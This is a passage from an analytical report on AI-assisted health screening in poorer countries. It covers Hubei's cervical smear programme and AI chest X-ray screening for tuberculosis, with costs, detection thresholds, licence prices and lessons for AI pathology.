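The share of Chinese women aged 35 to 64 who have ever been screened for cervical cancer rose from 36.8% in 2018–2019 to 51.5% in 2023–2024, according to China Daily's *China meets national cervical cancer screening goal*. But *Cervical Cancer Incidence and Mortality Trends in China* finds no nationwide fall in cases or deaths yet, especially among rural women. These national figures cannot show the effect of a single province's programme, which might be too small and too recent to change them, and most screening elsewhere in China may not have used AI.

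### Could a low-income country copy Hubei?

The equipment is probably the easiest part to copy. One of Landing's laboratory scanners, processing 1,000 slides a day for 250 days a year, could handle 250,000 smears a year, enough to screen 750,000 women once every three years. At Hubei's price, the screening would cost about $1.75 million a year.

Following up abnormal results is harder than running the tests. If those 250,000 tests found abnormal smears at Hubei's rate, about 14,600 women a year would need a closer examination. Hubei generally has a maternal and child health hospital in each county and city that can do these examinations and take biopsies. In a country without such hospitals, many women would be worried by an abnormal result and have few places to go for an examination.

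Hubei had 4G in every village and identity cards that linked each woman to her sample, but political support may have mattered most. The researchers who interviewed the managers concluded that government leadership contributed more to the programme's success than AI did, because the province paid for the tests and judged local governments on how many women they screened. They had expected AI to be the main reason. They observe that most poorer countries lack the laws and policies for such a programme, and test women only when they happen to visit a clinic.

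A country could still borrow Hubei's design, in which clinics only collect the cells, put them in preserving liquid and send them to a central laboratory. One large laboratory can secure its power supply and keep its stains consistent much more easily than 50 small hospitals can, which would address the problems at the Kenyan and Tanzanian sites. But Landing issued reports one to ten days after a sample arrived, by which time the woman had gone home. The Kenyan design could in principle give an answer during the same visit, but only if every hospital can stain its slides reliably. The central laboratory looks like the better choice in places with good roads and phone numbers for most patients. Where people travel for a day to reach a clinic and rarely come back, testing on the spot may find more disease, even if the results are less consistent.

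Ji and colleagues say that the technology is already in use in Pakistan, and the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal promotes its export to other developing countries. Neither source gives results from Pakistani patients, which would be a much better guide for poorer countries than more results from Hubei. A country that can buy and process HPV tests would also have less reason to build a smear laboratory because, as Stanek-Widera and colleagues note, WHO prefers HPV testing for the first screen.

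### Who gets the tests within a country?

A programme can reach a poor country or province and still miss its poorest people. Hubei's programme seems to have done well at reaching them. Rural women made up 67.5% of those it screened in 2022–2023, although only about 37% of the province's residents are rural. The two counts may define "rural" differently, but local figures show a similar pattern. By January 2023, the programme had screened 8.2% of eligible women in Wuhan, the provincial capital, and 17.0% in mountainous Enshi. In the earlier programme, health workers travelled by bus to take samples from women who could not easily reach a clinic.

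This is the best evidence at level 6, but it is incomplete because the published counts do not separate women having their first test from women who had been screened before. Many of the women in Hubei were probably having their first test. China has offered free screening to rural women since 2009, but Ma and colleagues put its coverage at only 30% by 2019.

The advantage for rural women also shrinks after the first test. Managers in the interviews said that follow-up reached about 70% of the women who needed it, and a smaller share in rural areas. Some women did not answer the telephone, and migrant workers had moved away before their results arrived. Managers also said that some women stayed away from screening because of distance or family duties, and that others thought one normal result protected them permanently. The researchers did not interview the women themselves, so these explanations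 come only from the managers.

In southern Africa, delays in cancer diagnosis often start before a patient reaches anyone who could take a biopsy. *The critical gaps in early cancer diagnosis across southern Africa* (Davison, 2026) reports on a study of 34 public health facilities in South Africa and Zimbabwe. Many primary care clinics had very few doctors, particularly in rural areas, and remote clinics often lacked the means to contact a specialist. Some areas kept their ambulances for emergencies, so patients with suspected cancer had to find their own transport. Patients took weeks or months to reach a specialist hospital, and AI software installed there would shorten only the last part of the wait.

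None of these studies compares public with private patients. Private hospitals may find it easier to buy a scanner, and if they adopt AI first, the tools could widen the gap between people who can pay and those who cannot. Little research has examined whether this is happening. Tapera and Mgutshini (*Between the hype and harm*, 2026) looked for evidence on how AI in health care affects marginalised people in sub-Saharan Africa. They found 23 sources, mostly commentary, ethics and policy papers. Only four were empirical studies, and the evidence came largely from South Africa and Nigeria.

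Published studies are also a poor guide to how many tools clinics abandon after a pilot. Teams have good reason to publish when their software works, but much less reason to report that a clinic stopped using it once the grant ended, the scanner broke or the stain ran out. Funders could check cheaply by asking each clinic, a year after the project finished, how many patients it had tested with the tool in the past month.

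## What does AI chest X-ray screening for tuberculosis show about reaching patients at scale?

Outside China, there is little published evidence that AI pathology tools have reached large numbers of patients. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) has been used much more widely. TB is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, and the standard treatment is six months of drugs. It made an estimated 10.7 million people ill in 2024 and killed 1.23 million (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the analog divide*). Yet almost 2.5 million people a year develop TB and are never diagnosed, writes Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, a large international funder of TB programmes, in *A New Front Line*.

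Many people with TB don't know they are ill. Codlin and colleagues note that over 80% do not report a cough lasting more than two weeks, the most common reason for referral. An X-ray can reveal the disease earlier, but low- and middle-income countries have few radiologists to read it. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, Vijayan, Nair and colleagues (2026) cite 1.9 radiologists per million people in these countries, compared with 97.9 in high-income countries. These researchers all work for Qure.ai, which sells software to fill that gap.

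### How a screening programme uses CAD

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that scores an image for signs of disease. A typical TB programme works like this:

1. A health worker takes a digital chest X-ray, often in a van or with a battery-powered machine.
2. The software gives the image a score within seconds, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.
3. If the score is above a threshold that the programme has chosen, the person coughs up a sample of sputum.
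4. A laboratory tests the sputum, usually with Xpert, a cartridge that detects the bacterium's DNA.
5. People with a positive result start treatment.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended computer-aided detection (CAD) since 2021 as an alternative to human readers for chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. It named three products then and three more in 2025. The recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence of low to moderate certainty, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review with a co-author at WHO.

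CAD can work without an expert checking the images, unlike the AI systems for cervical smears, because the sputum test rules out most of its false alarms for about $10 each.

The AI's score is not the percentage chance that someone has TB. In a Ugandan programme, fewer than 8% of sputum tests would have been positive if only people scoring at least 0.5 had given a sample. Scores also vary with the X-ray machine, the population and the software version. In *Scanned*, Min, Halton and colleagues (2025), who work for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, therefore want programmes to set the threshold for sputum testing locally. They report that many users don't know they can change the threshold and may keep the manufacturer's setting.

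### Missed cases and sputum tests

The Ugandan programme shows what the choice of threshold costs. Johnson, Isooba and colleagues (2026), in *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis*, used a threshold of 0.1, far lower than programmes normally choose, and calculated what higher ones would have meant. For every 1,000 people X-rayed:

| Threshold | Sputum tests | People found with TB | Cost per person found |
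|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 161 | 5.6 | $1,299 |
| 0.2 | 112 | 5.3 | $1,211 |
| 0.3 | 89 | 5.2 | $1,163 |
| 0.4 | 74 | 5.0 | $1,159 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 4.8 | $1,151 |

Raising the threshold for sputum testing from 0.1 to 0.5 would have avoided 60% of the tests but missed one in seven of the people found with tuberculosis. The average cost per person found hardly changes, because a stricter threshold saves money on sputum tests but spreads the cost of the X-rays over fewer cases.

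The last few cases cost more to find than the average case. Each extra person found costs $1,329 when the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, and $2,816 when it is lowered from 0.3 to 0.1. A well-funded programme might accept that, but one with only 70 cartridges for every 1,000 people has to use a threshold near 0.5. The table also leaves out anyone with TB who scored below 0.1, because the programme did not test their sputum.

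### What the software costs

Companies sell CAD in two main ways. Under a per-read licence, the programme pays for each X-ray the software reads. Under a per-device licence, it pays a fixed fee for each X-ray machine, however many images the machine takes.

In July 2026 Unitaid, a funder hosted by WHO, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) announced lower prices for two WHO-recommended products, DeepTek's Genki and Delft Imaging's CAD4TB. Each now costs $2,500 to $2,850 a year per X-ray unit, or $7,500 for three years, compared with $7,000 to $12,000 a year before (CHAI, 2026). The fee includes unlimited scans, installation, training, updates and maintenance. CHAI describes the cut as "up to 65 percent", which fits a fall from $7,000 to $2,500, but a programme that had been paying $12,000 would save more than 75%.

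Public and non-profit buyers in all 138 low- and middle-income countries can use the agreements, but commercial clinics cannot. Sands points out that the most vulnerable people often first seek help at private clinics and pharmacies.

Many programmes bought their AI software licences with donors' money, and these are now expiring while aid budgets shrink. CHAI says that domestic budgets could not cover the old renewal prices. A programme that cannot renew still has its X-ray machine but can no longer use the software to read the images.

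A per-device licence is cheaper than paying per read only if the machine takes enough X-rays. Qure.ai charged 25 rupees (about 30 US cents) per read in India in 2023. At that rate, a licence fee of $2,500 to $2,850 breaks even at roughly 8,200 to 9,300 X-rays a year, or 33 to 38 a day over 245 working days. The Ugandan teams averaged 47 a day, so they would have saved money with the new licence. At the old price of $7,000, they would have needed about 94 a day to break even.

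The X-ray equipment costs far more than the software. Min and colleagues put the price of a portable machine with accessories, CAD software and a three-year warranty extension at up to $100,000. Unitaid and CHAI negotiated lower prices for portable machines in 2025.

### Costings from Africa

Johnson and colleagues costed an ongoing trial in eight areas within 200 kilometres of Kampala. It compares screening in public places with screening next to a health facility. The costing covers 90,668 people X-rayed between November 2022 and April 2025. They timed each step, from registration to the delivery of results, and divided the costs of staff, equipment, space and supplies among the steps. Screening cost $4.41 a person, and sputum tests for those who needed them raised the average to $7.32.

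Harkare, Verjans and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening*, costed a trial of 20,023 adults in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, and the mountainous Butha-Buthe district of Lesotho. The trial ran from September 2022 to September 2024. They counted the resources each team used and priced them using invoices and public salary scales.

A third costing comes from north-east Nigeria, where teams held 66 health camps for nomadic communities between July and December 2022 (Garg, John and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*). The Nigerian column below assumes that only people with an AI score above the threshold of 0.3 have sputum tests.

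| | Uganda | South Africa and Lesotho | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 90,668 | 20,023 | 5,297 |
| People found with TB | 511 | 72 | 81 |
| Found per 1,000 screened | 5.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Cost per person screened, with sputum tests | $7.32 | $20 | $12 |
| Cost per person found | $1,299 | $5,454 | $758 |
| Software's estimated share of the total | About 3% at the 2026 price | 4% | 2% |

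The software accounts for a small share of the cost everywhere. In South Africa and Lesotho, a CAD reading cost $0.80, compared with $10.51 for an Xpert test. If the software had been free, the cost per person found with tuberculosis would have fallen by only $222, to about $5,230. At Uganda's volume, the new licence price is $0.22 to $0.25 per X-ray, compared with $0.60 to $1.04 under the old one. The new price would save roughly $70 to $140 per person found. The Nigerian share is the least certain, because Garg and colleagues treated a $9,000 licence as equipment that lasts five years. If the programme had to pay that amount every year, the share would be nearer 8%.

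Finding one person with tuberculosis cost about four times as much in South Africa and Lesotho as in Uganda, because screening each person cost 2.7 times as much and the teams found about a third fewer cases per 1,000 people screened. Staff accounted for more than half the cost in South Africa, where nurses went from door to door. Vehicle hire was the largest cost in Lesotho, because the teams kept moving between small, scattered villages. The conditions that leave people underserved, such as distance, also make them expensive to reach, and better software does not reduce the travel needed.

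The two costings give different but compatible results on scale, because a busier team lowers the cost per person, but a programme that grows by adding teams pays for each one. In Uganda, a drop from 47 X-rays a day to 10 would raise the cost per person found to $3,833, while a rise to 80 would lower it to $985. Harkare and colleagues estimate that screening 100,000 people instead of 20,000 would save nothing overall.

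A cheaper way to choose who gets a sputum test would also help, but the one tried in the South Africa and Lesotho trial failed. Under this second rule, applied to the same participants, people with intermediate scores had a blood test for inflammation, and only those among them with a raised result had an Xpert test. The rule found 60 people with tuberculosis instead of 72, at a cost of $7,486 each, and the blood tests cost more than the Xpert cartridges they saved.

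### X-rays or questions about symptoms?

Asking people about symptoms needs no machine or licence. In Nigeria, testing sputum from people who reported any symptom found 77 cases at $636 each, which was cheaper per case than using the X-ray score. Adding X-rays to the symptom questions found 8 more cases, at about $2,100 per additional case.

Symptom screening looked cheap partly because many of the people it flagged never had the test. Only 906 of the 3,083 people with symptoms gave a sample that went to the laboratory, compared with 738 of the 769 people flagged by the X-ray score. Testing everyone with symptoms would have cost more and probably found more cases.

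The result also depends on how many people with TB have no symptoms. Garg and colleagues, who include staff of the Stop TB Partnership, an international body that promotes TB screening, estimate that X-rays cost less per case found once about 30% of those cases are symptom-free. The share was 10% in their camps and more than 60% in a crowded district of Manila where Médecins Sans Frontières screens.

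### CAD or a radiologist?

The African costings do not compare software with human readers. Studies in the Philippines and India do, and they generally find the software cheaper.

The USAID-funded *Good Practices and Promising Interventions, Technical Series No. 8* (2021, updated 2022) modelled ten years of X-ray screening in a public hospital in the Philippines, using data from two large hospitals that already used computer-aided detection (CAD). Compared with asking about symptoms, screening with CAD cost 43,376 pesos for each year of healthy life saved, and screening with human readers cost 47,667. The 9% difference comes entirely from cost, because the model assumed that both methods would find the same number of patients. CAD needed more equipment at the start but saved the yearly pay of an extra reader.

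*Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening* (Raval, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of reading an X-ray at 100 rupees ($1.21) with a radiologist, 30 rupees with Qure.ai's qXR and 22 rupees with Genki. India's health ministry funded the study, and the manufacturers provided the figures for software costs.

Much of Genki's cost advantage comes from volume. The study spread the cost of six installations over 93,486 patients, while a radiologist read X-rays for only 2,731. If one Genki installation had served 2,731 people, the software would have cost 104 rupees a scan instead of 18, and the radiologist would have been slightly cheaper. The study also concludes that Genki costs more overall than a radiologist despite its lower cost per scan, apparently because it compares total costs for groups of very different sizes. It measures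 only the cost of interpreting an X-ray, so it cannot show how much it costs to find a person with TB using either method.

A later Indian study found a clearer trade-off. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray (DeepCXR) for Pulmonary Tuberculosis Screening*, presented in September 2026, Raval and colleagues, some of them at the government's health research department, modelled 1,000 people, 150 of whom had TB. DeepCXR saved 51,330 rupees compared with radiologists, but it missed about two more cases and wrongly flagged 318 people, while the radiologists wrongly flagged 94. The saving comes to 229 rupees for each extra false alarm, or about $2.80 at the 2023 exchange rate, roughly a quarter of the cost of an Xpert test in South Africa and Lesotho. Unless the total already includes sputum tests, testing the extra people wrongly flagged would more than use up the saving.

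Other products do better against human readers. In Ho Chi Minh City, Codlin and colleagues compared the Genki software with ten TB clinicians on 1,466 X-rays. When the software was set to match the clinicians' average sensitivity of 79%, its specificity was 95% and theirs was 85%. Some of the difference between the studies may come from the readers, since only half of the Vietnamese clinicians had a certificate in radiology. A programme that already has good radiologists gains less from CAD, and 13 of 55 national TB programmes in a survey said that having enough radiologists was a reason not to adopt it.

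### Who pays, and how many people have they reached?

The Global Fund reports spending over $193 million between 2021 and 2025 on AI-enabled TB screening in more than 20 countries (Sands, in *How AI Is Accelerating the Fight Against an Ancient Killer*). Sands does not say how many people were screened with this money or how many started treatment. It would be enough to find about 149,000 people with TB at Uganda's cost per person found, or about 35,000 at the cost in South Africa and Lesotho.

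Poorer countries depend heavily on such donors. Macpherson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening*, surveyed 60 national TB programmes between December 2021 and March 2022. In 79% of the low-income countries, money for screening came mainly from international donors, and none of these countries relied only on its own budget. Fourteen of the 42 countries that screened with X-rays used CAD, but only four used it for most of their screening. CAD use has probably grown since then, because the survey took place early in the Global Fund's spending.

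The largest figures for reach come from companies and funders:

| Programme | Who reports the figure | People screened | People found with TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft Imaging's products, over 90 countries | The company | 55 million | Not given |
| 33 mobile clinics, South Africa | Stop TB Partnership | Over 450,000 | Not given |
| Tondo district, Manila | Médecins Sans Frontières, which runs the programme | Over 20,000 | Nearly 5% |
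| Trial areas near Kampala, Uganda | Trial researchers | 90,668 | 511 |
| South Africa and Lesotho | Trial researchers | 20,023 | 72 |
| Three public facilities in Chhattisgarh, India | Study researchers | 2,745 | 162 |

Delft's 55 million is a poor measure of CAD's reach because the company also sells X-ray machines and maternal health products. The South African figure comes from allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* (2026). Even if these totals are much too high, CAD has reached far more people in poor countries than any AI pathology tool outside China.

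The Indian study took place in a mainly tribal area, and the software read X-rays taken for any reason. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* reports that TB diagnoses rose by 80% compared with the same months a year earlier. The rise is encouraging, but this comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as more staff or a new supply of tests.

Sands presents the worldwide fall in undiagnosed TB, from about 4 million people in 2020 to 2.7 million in 2023, alongside the Global Fund's work on AI. The COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted diagnosis, and much of the fall was a recovery from that disruption, since the figure for 2019 was 3.2 million. Better laboratory tests could also explain part of the fall.

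Equipment does not always reach patients after a funder has bought it. Min and colleagues have seen CAD systems that staff left unused or used incorrectly because nobody had provided instructions and follow-up support. Some countries allow portable X-ray machines only inside specially shielded rooms, so health workers cannot take them to villages. National priorities can also limit who gets screened. In the survey, 23% of TB programmes rated people in remote areas a low priority for screening, and 18% said the same of the urban poor.

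### From a positive X-ray to treatment

People can drop out after the X-ray, as women in Hubei did after an abnormal smear. A 2019 review of the Philippine TB programme, which USAID cites, found that only 35 to 48% of people with an abnormal X-ray in mobile vans then had an Xpert test. The review attributed this to a shortage of cartridges and slow X-ray results. CAD removes the delay in X-ray results but can worsen the cartridge shortage, because it flags people faster than a laboratory can test them. In the hospital model, USAID expected X-ray screening to find 617 more people with TB each year but to put only about 120 more on treatment.

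Only 39% of the countries that Macpherson and colleagues surveyed collected all seven figures WHO recommends, from the number of people eligible for screening to the number who complete treatment. Most of the surveyed countries counted diagnoses, but only about half knew how many people were eligible, so the rest could not work out what share of those people they had reached.

The best evidence that CAD speeds up treatment comes from a randomised trial in Malawi, summarised by Garg and colleagues. It offered X-rays with CAD, along with HIV screening, to people who came to a primary health centre with symptoms. The combination found more TB and HIV and shortened the time to treatment, but it was not cost-effective within the eight weeks of the trial. These patients had already reached a clinic, so the trial provides little evidence about people who never do.

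### Deaths and transmission

Untreated TB can kill and spreads through the air, so finding people earlier ought to save lives and prevent infections. Trials of community screening offer some support for this. In the ACT3 trial in Viet Nam, health workers screened whole communities door to door every year for four years. TB was then 44% less common than in communities without the visits (*Community-Wide Active Case Finding for Tuberculosis*). Infection rates among the youngest children did not differ. Infection was half as common among older children in the screened communities, but the researchers added that analysis after the trial (*Pediatric Tuberculosis*).

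An earlier trial, ZAMSTAR, found no difference between communities. It used mobile clinics instead of home visits and a less sensitive sputum test, and it found only a quarter of the cases recorded in the communities it served. Screening may therefore need to reach nearly everyone, year after year, to reduce transmission, and few programmes can afford that at $7 to $20 a person.

Both trials tested screening, not the CAD software that reads the X-rays. CAD could contribute to the benefit where it makes mass screening possible, but nobody has shown that in a trial. Nguyen and colleagues find that evidence linking CAD to survival, lasting cure or quality of life remains limited. CAD therefore has less direct evidence on deaths than cervical screening in Hubei does.

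### Clinics that still use film

Many clinics in poorer countries still print X-rays on film, but most CAD products can read only digital files. Genki can also read a photograph of a film, which would spare a clinic the cost of a digital machine. Codlin and colleagues tested Genki on such photographs by printing their 1,466 digital X-rays on film and photographing the films with a mobile phone.

The software worked nearly as well on the photographs. When it was set to find 91% of people with TB, specificity was 89% on the digital files and 81% on the photographs. Among 1,000 people without TB, the photographs would produce about 190 false alarms, compared with 107 for the digital files. A clinic using film would therefore need more sputum tests.

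An ordinary clinic will probably get worse results, because the researchers made fresh prints on a good printer and photographed them in a darkened room, with the film on a light box and the phone on a tripod. Only 58 people in the sample had TB. The team also had not tested anyone whose X-ray looked normal to both a radiologist and another CAD product, so it would have counted any TB cases they both missed as healthy. A study of old films photographed by busy nurses would be more useful to a rural clinic.

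### What could pathology copy?

TB had several advantages that pathology mostly lacks:

| | CAD for TB | AI pathology | Could pathology copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this person need a sputum test? | Hundreds of diagnoses | Yes, for a few narrow tasks |
| Image | A digital X-ray, ready at once | A slide that a laboratory must prepare and scan | Only partly |
| Confirmation | A cartridge test for about $10 | Often a biopsy and an expert's opinion | Rarely |
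| Standards | WHO recommendation and minimum accuracy | No equivalent for most tasks | Yes |
| Buyer | National programmes and a few large donors | Individual hospitals | Yes, with enough demand |

X-ray screening is cheap per person because each machine can screen many people. The portable unit in Nigeria cost $75,000, slightly more than the cheapest standard slide scanners. But at the rate achieved in Uganda, one unit takes about 11,600 X-rays a year, so over five years it costs about $1.30 per person. In a laboratory as small as the one in Tanguiéta, a $70,000 slide scanner would cost $26 per patient over the same period. An X-ray team can also screen more people by driving to a market or a prison, whereas a pathology laboratory has to wait for surgeons to send samples.

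The sputum test is even harder to replace. It corrects the software's mistakes and also labels the X-ray, because each result shows whether a flagged person had TB. Programmes therefore produce labels during normal care, although deciding who owns this data is no easier than in pathology. Cancer has no cheap cartridge test that can confirm the diagnosis. AI triage of HPV-positive women comes closest to the TB model, but confirming a result still takes a trained person and often a biopsy.

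Independent testing would be easier for pathology to copy. FIND, a Geneva non-profit, compares CAD products on a collection of X-rays that comes mainly from LMICs, so a country can see how rival products perform on the same images. A similar collection of slides would spare each hospital some of the cost of choosing a product, though each would still have to test it locally. WHO also publishes minimum targets for TB screening tests, such as 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Pathology software has few such targets, so a buyer cannot easily tell whether an AUC of 0.85 is good enough.

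Pooled buying could also lower prices, but an agreement that covered only software would leave out most of the cost. In a laboratory that scans 5,000 slides a year, a yearly software fee of $2,850 per scanner would add 57 cents a slide, while the scanner itself might cost $6 a slide. A pathology agreement would help more if it also covered scanners, repairs and stains. To get a similar discount, buyers would have to agree on one or two tasks and order the same equipment for many laboratories at once, as national TB programmes can.

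TB treatment is also much easier to deliver than treatment for most cancers. Indonesia now starts patients on TB drugs at more than 460 local health centres instead of distant hospitals, according to Sands. A nurse can hand out the tablets, whereas breast cancer patients may need surgery, chemotherapy and radiotherapy. An agreement on scanners or software would not provide those treatments.
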